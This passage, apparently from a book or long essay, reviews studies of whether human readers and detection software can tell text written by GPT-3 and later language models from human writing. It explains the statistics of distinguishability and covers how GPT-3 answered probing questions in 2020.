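OpenAI had tested only whether people could spot news articles written by GPT-3. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That’s ‘Human’ Is Not Gold*, tested stories and recipes as well as news. They collected 50 human texts of each kind, including Reddit stories that begin "Once upon a time", and had GPT-2 and GPT-3 write 50 of each. For each combination of model and genre, 130 Mechanical Turk workers judged five texts apiece, for a total of 780 people and 3,900 judgments.

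The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when it came from GPT-3. Their accuracy fell most on stories, from 62% to 48%. Recipes were hard to judge even with GPT-2, probably because a recipe leaves a writer little freedom.

Clark and colleagues' figures can also be used to calculate how often people took GPT-3's texts for human, which OpenAI did not publish. The workers called about 64% of GPT-3's texts human, and about the same share of the texts written by people.

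Clark and colleagues then tried to train a new set of 1,170 workers in three ways. Workers who read instructions to watch for repetition and false statements and to ignore grammar and style reached 52% accuracy. Those who judged three practice texts and saw the right answers with explanations reached 55%, and those who compared three pairs of texts, each with one by a human and one by GPT-3, reached 53%. Only the practice texts brought a statistically significant gain overall, and it was too uneven to be significant in any one genre.

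The practice texts seem to have worked by making people more willing to suspect a machine. Trained workers called 47% of GPT-3's stories human, compared with 64% without training, while training hardly changed how they judged human stories. But the training took only a few minutes before a job of five texts, so it is weak evidence of what longer training could do.

### Rules of thumb that mislead

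Clark and colleagues also asked workers to explain their verdicts, and sorted 150 of the untrained workers' answers. About 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar or tone, and 25% concerned what the text said. The rest were beliefs about what machines can do. One worker wrote that AI usually "has terrible grammer", and another thought no machine would understand a pirate who wanted to be home with his wife and son. Neither belief fit GPT-3, which spelled very well and had been trained on many stories about homesick sailors.

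Some workers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine, and they disagreed in the same way about formality and clarity. After the practice texts, half of the reasons they gave concerned content, double the share before practice. Content was a better clue, but their accuracy barely improved.

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman tested whether people could tell if a self-introduction was written by a person or a machine. Participants took family words and first-person pronouns as signs of a human author, although both were as common in the machine's texts as in people's. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, accuracy was between 50% and 52%.

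A rule like that does worse than guessing once somebody exploits it. Suppose a reader calls an introduction human if it mentions family, and 30% of both human and machine introductions do. The reader is right half the time. If someone then publishes only the machine texts that mention family, the reader still calls 30% of the human texts human but now calls all the machine texts human too, and accuracy falls to 15%. Jakesch and colleagues tested this kind of manipulation in three further experiments and found that a system could use people's rules of thumb to write text that seemed "more human than human".

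Surface signs can sometimes help. In *A moral Turing test*, readers had a weak ability to spot machine-written justifications of moral judgements, and length, typing errors and first-person wording all affected how often they succeeded. First-person wording was apparently some guide here, though it was none in the introductions. Readers can't know whether it will help in a particular genre unless they have seen labelled examples from that genre.

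### Scarecrow: asking what is wrong with the text

The raters in these experiments read a passage and gave an overall verdict. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, thought such quick verdicts might miss real differences. They also used Mechanical Turk workers, but asked them to mark each problem in a paragraph, name its type and explain it, a method they called Scarecrow.

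Each worker received $40 to study the error types and take a test, and only those who scored at least 90 out of 100 went on. They then read the opening sentence of a January 2020 news article, followed by a paragraph that continued it. The paragraph came from the original article, from GPT-3 or from one of three smaller models, and the workers did not know which. Ten workers marked each of about 1,300 paragraphs, for a total of more than 41,000 marks.

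Eight of the ten types are errors. The other two, "needs Google" and "technical jargon", cover passages that a reader could not assess without help. With the same sampling settings for all the models, GPT-3 compared with the human journalists as follows:

| Type | What the worker marks | Who had more |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and usage | Missing, extra or wrong words | GPT-3 |
| Off-prompt | Text that ignores or contradicts the opening sentence | GPT-3 |
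| Redundant | Repeated words or ideas | GPT-3 |
| Self-contradiction | A statement that conflicts with an earlier one | GPT-3 |
| Incoherent | Confusing text that fits no other error type | GPT-3 |
| Bad math | Wrong sums or conversions | No clear difference |
| Encyclopedic | Facts the worker knows to be false | GPT-3 |
| Commonsense | Violations of everyday knowledge | GPT-3 |
| Needs Google | Claims the worker would have to look up | Humans |
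| Technical jargon | Terms that need expertise | Humans |

GPT-3 made fewer factual and common-sense errors than the small models and was more coherent, but it was little better at grammar or staying on the subject. In one paragraph about Apple's rumoured car, GPT-3 wrote that Apple was developing a Lincoln Navigator, an existing car from another company.

GPT-3's repetition was also harder to identify than GPT-2's. GPT-2 would repeat a word, as in "starting to start", while GPT-3 restated an idea. Dou and colleagues give an example about productivity, Porr's favourite subject. GPT-3 advises readers to focus on the task and not on their productivity, then repeats the advice twice in slightly different words, which a reader of self-help might take for emphasis.

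The "needs Google" result fits the idea that vague prose makes machine text harder to spot. Workers marked more claims to look up in journalists' paragraphs than in GPT-3's, even though GPT-3 was imitating news, where specific claims are the norm. The workers did not look anything up, so the marks measure how many such claims a text makes, not how many are true.

GPT-3's error rate depended heavily on its settings. When the software always picked the most likely token, GPT-3 repeated itself so much that it did worse than the larger version of GPT-2. Adding a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time the model uses it, made that setting the best one, and workers then marked about as few errors in GPT-3's paragraphs as in the journalists'.

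The totals were about equal, so Dou and colleagues checked whether the marked errors were real. One of them examined 80 marked errors from each source, ten of each type, leaving out formatting faults. After weighting by how common each type was, they estimated that 48% of the errors marked in GPT-3's text were real, against 9% in the human text. GPT-3 therefore made about five times as many real errors. The ratio is rough because one person checked a small sample, but a better sample is unlikely to eliminate so large a gap.

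The workers' marks also help explain why quick verdicts fail. When one worker marked something, others usually had too, but each worker missed most of what the rest found. A typical worker marked about 9% of the words that the other nine combined had marked for self-contradiction, and 2% for breaches of common sense. These were trained workers reading one paragraph, and their only task was to find faults. An untrained rater with 25 articles to get through would presumably notice less. Dou and colleagues did not ask anyone to guess the author, so their experiment shows that differences existed but not how well people could have used them to identify machine text.

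### Five people who use language models for writing

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to guess whether articles were written by a human or a model, and looked for readers who were good at it. They took non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each article, they gave a model the title, subtitle, length and publication and had it write its own version. Readers judged 60 articles in each round, half of them written by humans, and explained every verdict in a paragraph. Readers did not learn which of their verdicts were right.

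The first round used articles generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four readers who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of the machine's articles but also wrongly labeled about half of the human ones as machine-written. Their accuracy was about 52%, the same as OpenAI's raters had in 2020, and they were confident in their answers. A fifth reader, who edited machine-written text every day, was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues recruited four more people with similar backgrounds to the fifth reader's, and these five averaged about 94% on the same articles.

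These five experts then judged articles written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, articles written by GPT-4o and paraphrased by software, and articles written by o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study. In the last round, o1-pro was instructed to avoid the signs the experts had named. Over all five rounds, the experts' majority verdict was right for 299 of 300 articles. The one mistake was an o1-pro article that the majority judged to be human-written.

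Much of that record comes from voting. On average, each expert was right about 91% of the time, which means about 28 mistakes in 300. If five such people made their mistakes independently, the majority would be wrong about twice in 300 articles, close to what happened. Voting can't do the same for weak judges, since a majority of five people who are each right 52% of the time is right only 54% of the time. The experts' mistakes were nearly independent because they looked for different things:

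| Expert | What the expert relied on | Machine articles caught | Human articles accused | Caught when o1-pro had instructions to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The names of people in the article, among other signs | 97% | 7% | 90% |
| 2 | Stock vocabulary, perfect grammar, lists of three | 88% | 12% | 87% |
| 3 | Perfect grammar, lists of three, formality | 59% | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | Flow, specific detail, the writer's motivation | 97% | 6% | 100% |
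| 5 | Whether quotations sounded like speech | 93% | 1% | 93% |

Vocabulary came up in 53% of the explanations. The experts knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament", whereas the untrained readers suspected any fancy word. Sentence patterns came up in 36%, especially "not only … but also" and examples in groups of three. The experts also mentioned grammar that was too clean, safe and humourless writing, quotations that all sounded like the rest of the article, and explanations that ran too long. Only Expert 1 noticed the recurring names, though an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

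A rule that works on some models can fail on others. Expert 3 did well until o1-pro, which used contractions and slang, and mistook nearly all of its articles for human writing. Expert 2, who had never used Claude, relied on a list of words learned from ChatGPT, caught fewer of Claude's articles and wrongly labelled 30% of the human ones in that round as machine-written. These readers had largely learned the habits of particular models, and all three models date from 2024. The sample is also small, with five experts and four other readers. The gap between the two groups is too wide for chance to be a good explanation, but five people can't show how common such readers are.

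Readers outside experiments may also use signs other than prose style. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that 4.4% accused the book of being machine-written. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" to mean shallow. Others gave evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or a chatbot's replies left in the text, and sometimes several reviewers of one book did so independently. Dibia did not try to establish which books machines had written. Still, a leftover chatbot reply is much stronger evidence than a dull style, as was the Reddit account's posting speed.

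### Chance-level results in 2026

Newer studies still report that people can't tell machine text from human text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements of news fragments by moving a slider between "machine" and "human". The machine-written fragments came from six models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. The average slider position was almost the same for machine and human texts.

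The study's design weakens that conclusion. About 98% of the fragments came from machines, because the researchers mainly wanted to compare the models with one another. If the judgements split the same way, only about 46 of them concerned human texts. With so few, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.4 standard deviations, enough for a judge to pick the human text from a pair about 61% of the time. A smaller ability could easily have gone undetected. Participants who said they were familiar with fake news also judged more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35, which suggests that some people can tell the difference.

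*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people did better than chance, and in six they reported that people did. Of 24 estimates for text, only two were reliably above 50%. One came from 576 Hungarian readers of narrative texts, who were right 66% of the time. The other came from people in a written conversation who were warned that their partner might be an AI. They were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who weren't warned.

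Ramos judged reliability by the number of raters in a study, regardless of how many texts each had read, and this hides skilled individuals. Two experienced raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Counting them as two observations gives a range of roughly 33% to 100%, which includes chance. Russell and colleagues' study is not in the review, but the same method would give a range of 47% to 99% for their five experts, who were 91% accurate over 1,500 verdicts. The method suits the question of how people in general perform, but it can't show that no one performs well.

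In a study that drew wide press coverage in August 2026, readers struggled to tell ChatGPT's short stories from human ones and often rated ChatGPT's higher, at least until they learned who had written them, as Mehrotra (2026) wrote in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. The study had 1,682 participants, according to Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site. Cambridge University Press published it, the news agency dpa (2026) reported, and CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) links it to the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University and the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*.

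If readers consistently prefer the machine's stories, they are responding to some difference between those stories and human ones. Suppose the machine's stories score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. A reader who saw one of each and guessed that the better one was the machine's would be right about 58% of the time. But readers tend to take good writing as a sign of a human author, so they misuse the information in their own ratings, much as the Mechanical Turk workers misused spelling.

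### Who "people" are

The claim that people cannot tell GPT-3's text from human text is well supported for unprepared online workers like OpenAI's raters. It is nearly true for workers with a few minutes of practice, who reached 55% accuracy. Nobody asked Scarecrow's trained workers who had written the paragraphs. For people with long experience of a model's writing, the only good evidence concerns other models, and those people could tell the models' text from human text.

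As far as the published record shows, nobody tested expert readers on GPT-3's text in 2020. *Machine Generated Text* (2022), a survey of detection methods, still said that choosing the best evaluators and training them thoroughly "would likely" help. There were hints that some readers would do well. The best students in Ippolito and colleagues' study had reached 85% with GPT-2, although the top score in any group is partly luck. Russell and colleagues also point to *Real or Fake Text?* (2022) as a study in which some people did very well. Its participants played a game in which they read a passage one sentence at a time and guessed where a machine took over from a person.

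It is unclear whether experts would have reliably recognised GPT-3's text. The chat models that Russell and colleagues used had consistent patterns, and an experienced reader could learn which words they overused. GPT-3 took its style from the prompt, so it had fewer such patterns, and a list of suspicious words might have been useless. But it drifted off the subject, repeated itself and contradicted itself more often than journalists do. A reader who had seen hundreds of its completions would have known to look for these faults, as Constantin did when carefully rereading GPT-2's samples.

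Turing wanted average interrogators, so the lack of a test with experienced readers may not matter much for his game. But the argument that GPT-3 passed has a second premise that nobody checked with the readers most likely to refute it. Such readers existed by the summer of 2020, among the early users who had spent weeks reading GPT-3's output.

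## Detection software and the statistical meaning of "indistinguishable"

Software might also have done better than OpenAI's raters. By 2020 researchers had detectors, programs that label a text as human or machine-written. Unlike a reader, a detector can check the probability of every word in an article. Probability theory also defines the second premise's phrase "cannot be told from human text" exactly, in terms of how well the best possible judge could distinguish the two kinds of text.

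### The best possible judge

When a human source, such as Newser's staff, and GPT-3 with a given prompt each write a news summary of about 200 words, each has some probability of writing one that belongs to a given collection, such as all possible summaries that mention a vote. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, defines the total variation distance, D, as the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities across all such collections. D is 0 if both sources are equally likely to write every text, and 1 if they never write the same text.

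Suppose every text is plain, hedged or ornate. Of the human texts, 50% are plain, 30% hedged and 20% ornate, while the machine's are 40% plain, 30% hedged and 30% ornate. The largest gap is 10 percentage points, so D = 0.10. A judge who sees equal numbers of human and machine texts does best by calling the ornate ones machine-written and the rest human. This judge is right about 30% of the machine's texts and 80% of the human ones, or 55% overall.

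In general, let H(E) and M(E) be the chances that the human and the machine write a text in collection E. A judge who calls everything in E machine-written, and everything else human, has an accuracy of

½M(E) + ½(1 − H(E)) = ½ + ½(M(E) − H(E))

The largest possible value of M(E) − H(E) is D, so the best possible accuracy is

(1 + D) / 2

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives the limit behind this formula from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics. It also proves that a judge reaches the limit by choosing the source more likely to have written the text. Strictly speaking, then, two sources are indistinguishable only if D = 0.

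If a judge is right with probability a when telling human text from machine text, the total variation distance D between the two must be at least 2a − 1. OpenAI's raters scored 52%, which implies a D of at least 0.04 if that was their true accuracy. Their score sets no upper limit on D, since another judge may see a difference that they missed. If D were 0.90, the best judge would be right 95% of the time, and OpenAI's raters could still have scored 52%.

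Accuracy reliably below 50% would also be evidence that the human and machine texts differ, as it is when a machine wins most of its Turing-test games. Brown and colleagues mention in a footnote that many of their raters scored below 50%, and that accuracy would fall below chance if a model's articles impressed people more than the human ones. But each rater gave at most 25 verdicts, and people who only guess would score below 50% nearly half the time.

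### How small differences add up

Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") for how well a judge separates two sources. Suppose each text gives the judge an impression of how machine-like it is, and that this impression can be written as a number. The numbers for human texts form a bell curve, and so do those for machine texts, but the machine's average is slightly higher. If both curves have the same width, d′ is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of width. A judge who puts the cut-off halfway between the averages is right with probability

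Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average.

A d′ of 0.10 gives an accuracy of 52%. The two curves then overlap almost completely, and a single text is nearly useless as evidence. But suppose the judge has n texts, knows that one author wrote them all, and adds up the impressions. The gap between the human and machine totals grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n, because the random ups and downs partly cancel. The d′ for the whole set is therefore √n times the d′ for one text:

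| Texts by the same author | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 400 | 2.00 | 84% |
| 1,600 | 4.00 | 98% |

The Reddit account that posted about once a minute would have produced 100 texts in under two hours. The starting value of 0.10 may be wrong for its answers, since they were not news articles, but the same calculation works for any value.

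The calculation assumes that the difference is equally large in every text and that the judge's impressions are independent of one another. People probably violate the second assumption. A judge who takes a formal tone as a sign of a machine will misjudge a formal human author no matter how many of that author's articles they read. If the judge's impressions of any two texts by one author have a correlation of just 0.1, accuracy on 100 texts is 56% instead of 69%, and reading more texts barely raises it.

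Chakraborty and colleagues were responding to Sadasivan and colleagues' argument that detection becomes impossible as D approaches zero. The argument holds for a single text, but if D for one post is above zero, D for all of a Twitter account's posts together rises towards 1 as posts accumulate. In Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, halving D for one post means that the judge needs about four times as many posts.

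### Ranking the words

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presented a detector that leaves a person to decide whether a machine wrote the text. A small language model, such as the smallest GPT-2, ranks all the words that could come at each point in the text, and the software colours the actual word by its rank. Words in the model's top 10 are green, those in the top 100 yellow, those in the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. After "The old man opened the", for example, "door" would probably be green and "parliament" purple.

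Human writers choose unlikely words more often than models do. Gehrmann and colleagues found that words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions appeared 2.4 times as often in real texts as in generated ones. GPT-2's story about unicorns sounded like a real press release when Constantin skimmed it, but the display showed no purple words and very few red ones.

They also tested the display on 35 students in a university course on language processing. The students judged five texts without colours, had a short tutorial, and judged five more with colours. Their accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the coloured texts always came second. Three of every five texts were machine-written, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%. The machine texts came from GPT-2 and from Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s program for reports on local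 sport and elections, so the experiment did not test GPT-3.

The colours work because the software that picks the words usually excludes unlikely ones. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) calculated how much evidence this leaves. Nucleus sampling picks each token only from the most likely ones, whose probabilities add up to about a threshold P. If people choose unlikely tokens as often as the model's probabilities imply, a human text of n tokens has a probability of about Pⁿ of staying within the threshold throughout.

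At P = 0.9, which Brown and colleagues used for their poems, the probability that every token in a person's text of nearly 300 tokens (about 200 words) falls within the allowed range is about 0.9³⁰⁰, or less than one in a trillion. The range often holds slightly more probability than P, as in the earlier example with "door", "box" and "letter", where it held 0.95, but even 0.95³⁰⁰ is only about one in five million. A judge with GPT-3's own probabilities, the prompt and the value of P could therefore almost always identify the source by checking whether any token falls outside the range. D for such texts is close to 1, even if readers can do no better than guess.

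### Classifiers trained on examples

OpenAI's raters had none of that information, and neither did most people who wanted to build a detector. The usual alternative in 2019 and 2020 was a classifier, a program trained on many texts whose authors are known and then used to label new ones.

Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to detect it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, like GPT-2, and learned from 120 gigabytes of news. To turn it into a detector, they took an earlier saved copy of the network, added a final layer that outputs "human" or "machine", and trained it on 5,000 articles of each type. It classified 92% of new articles correctly, while the best detectors based on other models reached 73%.

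"Defending Against Neural Fake News" attributes the detectability of machine-written articles to a dilemma in generating text. In training, a model continues only human text, but when it writes an article it continues its own. Its small oddities become part of the text it is continuing, so the article drifts further from human usage as it gets longer. Restricting the model to the most likely words, whose probabilities add up to a threshold P, limits the drift but leaves out the unlikely words that people sometimes use. Grover's articles were hardest to detect with P between about 0.94 and 0.98, and even then the Grover detector caught most of them. The best detector was the one whose estimates of which words are unlikely closely matched the generator's.

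Smaller detectors were also less accurate. One with 355 million parameters correctly classified about 80% of the largest Grover model's articles, and one with 124 million about 71%. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than any Grover model, which suggested that its text would be hard to detect with a smaller model.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that OpenAI had released for GPT-2. OpenAI trained RoBERTa, a model made to analyse text rather than write it, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. The detector was right about 95% of the time on passages of 510 tokens and about 90% of the time on passages of 70 words. By the formula above, 95% accuracy means that D was at least 0.90. In Ippolito and colleagues' experiment, Mechanical Turk workers had done no better than chance on GPT-2's passages,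 so a study of those workers alone would have found no difference between GPT-2's text and human writing.

Solaiman and colleagues expected larger models to be harder to detect, and thought that a good enough model would defeat any method based on the text alone. They recommended also looking at how quickly an account writes, which later exposed the Reddit bot.

### What detectors made of GPT-3

In *TURINGBENCH* (2021), Uchendu, Ma and colleagues tested whether software could tell GPT-3's news articles from those written by journalists. They collected 10,000 news articles, mostly about politics, from sources such as CNN and the *Washington Post*, and had 19 text generators write articles from the titles. Five detectors then tried to separate each generator's articles from the journalists'. To make this harder, the researchers cut every test article in half.

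They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of machine texts that a detector catches with the share of its accusations that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random on a balanced set scores about 0.5. On GPT-3's articles the results were as follows:

| Detector | What it had learned from | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | Grover's articles | 0.57 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | GPT-2's output | 0.53 |
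| GLTR, with a fixed rule for purple words | No labelled examples | 0.35 |
| BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa | GPT-3's articles in this collection | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | GPT-3's articles in this collection | 0.52 |

The average detection score was 0.55, the second lowest for any of the 19 generators. The detectors available when GPT-3 appeared were close to useless against it. GLTR's rule did worst, apparently because the much smaller GPT-2 gave low probabilities to enough of GPT-3's words that the text looked human.

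BERT's score shows that the texts did differ. If BERT made both types of mistake equally often, its accuracy was also 0.79, and D was at least 0.58. Length alone probably doesn't explain the score, even though GPT-3's articles averaged 130 words and the journalists' 233. BERT was trained on whole articles but tested on halves, and half of a journalist's article is about as long as a whole one by GPT-3, so a rule based on length would have failed in the test. Length may help to explain RoBERTa's failure, since RoBERTa was the only detector whose scores clearly depended on it.

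Uchendu and colleagues also asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge 50 of GPT-3's articles. The workers were right 44% of the time when they saw one article, and 58% when they had to choose between a human and a machine article. With so few articles, neither figure is reliably different from guessing.

Better detectors came later. *DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a method that makes small changes to a passage and measures how they affect its probability under a language model. The changes tend to lower the probability of text that the model wrote, while their effect on human text is less consistent. The method needs no labelled examples, and it separated GPT-3's text from human text about as well as classifiers trained for the purpose.

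Its faster successor, *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), did better on news and stories while using only public models with 6 billion parameters or fewer. The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher machine-likeness score than a random human text, and 0.5 means that it is guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues give the highest AUROC possible for any D:

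AUROC ≤ ½ + D − D²/2

From this inequality, each result gives a minimum for D and for the best possible judge's accuracy:

| GPT-3's texts | AUROC | D is at least | Best judge's accuracy is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.91 | 0.58 | 79% |
| Stories | 0.95 | 0.69 | 85% |
| Answers to biomedical questions | 0.76 | 0.31 | 65% |

These figures are estimates from samples, and people judged different texts. Still, Clark and colleagues' workers were right about 48% of the time on GPT-3's stories, and OpenAI's raters were right about 52% of the time on its news articles. The second premise is therefore false for news and stories if "cannot be told" covers every judge, but it remains plausible for online workers reading one article at a time.

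### Detectors in 2026

A good score in one test does not guarantee that a detector works elsewhere. *Fast-DetectGPT* reported an AUROC of 0.99 in its main tests, but three later groups measured 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46, according to *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026). In Creo and Ranganath's own comparison on 5,000 texts, OpenAI's old detector had an AUROC of 0.78. In 2023, several news outlets reported that detectors had labelled the US Constitution as machine-written.

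The false-positive rate, the share of human texts that a detector wrongly labels as machine-written, matters most to anyone accused of using a machine. With that rate held at 1%, OpenAI's old detector caught only 33% of the machine texts. If machines wrote 1 in 10,000 posts, as in the earlier blog example, only about 0.3% of the posts this detector flagged would be machine-written.

Detectors have since become much better. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) gave current chat models one document at a time, without web search, and asked who had written it. The 36,427 documents came from 24 public datasets and included student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught about 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini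 wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, so both companies had a stake in the outcome. Even with no errors in 9,687 texts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.03%. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 newer articles that Pangram classified as human, though some of the flagged articles may have been machine-written. The researchers also checked whether the models might have been trained on the public datasets. Accuracy on 200 stories from after the models' training was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

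A catch rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 0.01% mean that D for these texts is at least about 0.97. But if machines wrote only 1 in 10,000 posts, about half of the posts Gemini flagged would be by people.

Language models gained this ability recently. On a sample of 860 of the documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time in late 2026. A test with GPT-4o as the only judge would have found these texts nearly indistinguishable. Many of the texts also carry marks of the company whose model wrote them. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had written a text, it was right for 98% of those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. TuringBench was not among the 24 datasets, so the study does not show how well today's detectors would do on those GPT-3 articles.

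Texts are harder to detect when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose. The best detectors recognised the machine's part in these 81% to 83% of the time. Some of the edits were so small that the label "machine-written" is debatable. The lightest version in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on such texts, because it labels a text as AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold. None of their categories covers the reverse case, in which people cut and rearrange a machine's sentences, as the *Guardian*'s editors did.

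## What happened when people questioned GPT-3 and its successors

OpenAI's raters and the detectors were all given finished text. In the summer of 2020, a few people with access to GPT-3 asked it questions, as Turing's interrogator would have done. They knew they were typing to a machine and had no human to compare it with, so these were not Turing tests. But an interrogator could have asked the same questions, and the answers are the best evidence of how the 2020 model handled questioning.

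### Lacker's questions

For *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker used the question-and-answer prompt that OpenAI suggested. It contained five factual questions with correct answers, and each answer was a full sentence that repeated the wording of its question. GPT-3's own answers followed that pattern throughout.

GPT-3 was very good at trivia. It named Thomas Jefferson as president in 1801, put Toledo in the northwest corner of Ohio, and answered correctly that Capablanca beat Lasker to become world chess champion. Lacker thought it was better than people at such questions, so he advised judges not to rely on obscure trivia. GPT-3 also handled small talk, saying its favorite animal was a dog because dogs are loyal and friendly. Lacker wrote that ten years earlier, that conversation would have convinced him that a person was answering.

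Lacker then looked for facts too mundane for anyone to have written down, and asked which of two things was heavier. GPT-3 got four out of five right, and Lacker thought a person would get nearly all of them. Even that score may overstate what GPT-3 knew, because it named the second item every time. The heavier item came second in every question but one, which asked about a toaster and a pencil, and there GPT-3 chose the pencil. Each answer becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a run of second items makes another one more likely. Five questions are too few to show whether GPT-3 was comparing weights or following the pattern, but an interrogator could have found out by swapping the order of the items.

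GPT-3 did worst on Lacker's nonsense questions. Asked "How many eyes does my foot have?", it answered that the foot has two. It also answered that the sun and a blade of grass each have one eye, though it correctly answered that a spider has eight. It explained that you sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

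Questions with a false assumption, which a person would refuse to answer, had the same effect. GPT-3 named William Penn as president of the United States in 1700 and Queen Elizabeth I as president in 1600. Lacker found these good guesses fascinating because each person was a prominent political figure of the time with some connection to America.

The prompt helps to explain this. All five of its questions had answers, so GPT-3 was continuing a text that never showed "I don't know" or "that makes no sense" as a possible reply.

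A person might also play along with a silly question, and Lacker did not ask any people these questions. "With a sporgler, obviously" would be a very human reply to the question about the morgle. But GPT-3 answered one absurd question after another in solemn full sentences and then replied that it had understood them, which few people would do unless they were joking.

### Marcus and Davis's 157 runs

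Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 on a larger scale for their August 2020 article. OpenAI had put off their requests for access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts. Most were short stories that stopped where any reader could guess roughly what came next. In one, a lawyer due in court has stained suit trousers and a clean, stylish bathing suit. GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to the courthouse, where a bailiff leads the way to the courtroom. In another, somebody stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 then wrote that an unidentified man decided to start the Cremation Association of North America.

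All the main examples in the article were failures, but the full results it linked to were more mixed. Davis and Marcus (2022) reported in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that Summers-Stay ran about 80 distinct examples, almost all at two settings, for a total of 157 runs. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

A failure rate of 45% would be a serious problem in a Turing test. If an interrogator used four prompts like these in a five-minute game, and the results were independent, GPT-3 would fail at least one of them 91% of the time. But not every failure gives a machine away. When Marcus and Davis asked about the location of clothes left at the dry cleaner's, GPT-3 answered "I have a lot of clothes", which could pass for a joke. If only half of the failures seemed inhuman to the interrogator, four prompts would expose GPT-3 about 64% of the time.

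Even that may be too high, because the two researchers didn't test any people, so nobody knows how people would have scored. They also wrote the prompts and marked the answers themselves, on a strict scale. Some of their examples are hard. One asks what an astronaut on the Moon sees when she looks towards the Earth during a solar eclipse there. Another describes a photograph of several painters, including Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928, and the reader has to notice that it can't be genuine. Many people chatting online would get both wrong. But people wouldn't make some of the other mistakes, such as starting a cremation association in the middle of a story about lemonade.

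In 2022 Davis and Marcus reran all 80 of their examples on text-davinci-002, a newer version of GPT-3. The blogger Scott Alexander had tried six of the published failures on it and found that it got four right, but they pointed out that retesting only the failures can show improvement and not decline. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate rose from 45% to 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. Some answers got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, the 2020 model correctly answered seven, while the 2022 model answered five.

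They did find that the newer model was much less likely to give bizarre answers or wander off the subject. That probably matters more to an interrogator than the success rate, since people get arithmetic problems wrong too.

### The reply that the prompt was at fault

Several users objected that Lacker had tested the prompt as much as the model. Lacker accepted that GPT-3's behavior can change drastically with the prompt and linked to their examples. Gwern Branwen had shown that GPT-3 could express uncertainty and keep track of a series of operations if the prompt included similar problems with solutions. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a prompt in which an AI answers normal questions but says "yo be real" to nonsense.

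If a few lines in the prompt can get GPT-3 to treat a question about a giraffe's eyes differently from one about a foot's eyes, the network must have been able to tell the two apart. Lacker's transcript is therefore poor evidence that it couldn't. Using such a prompt in a Turing test wouldn't be cheating either, since people are allowed to program the machine beforehand.

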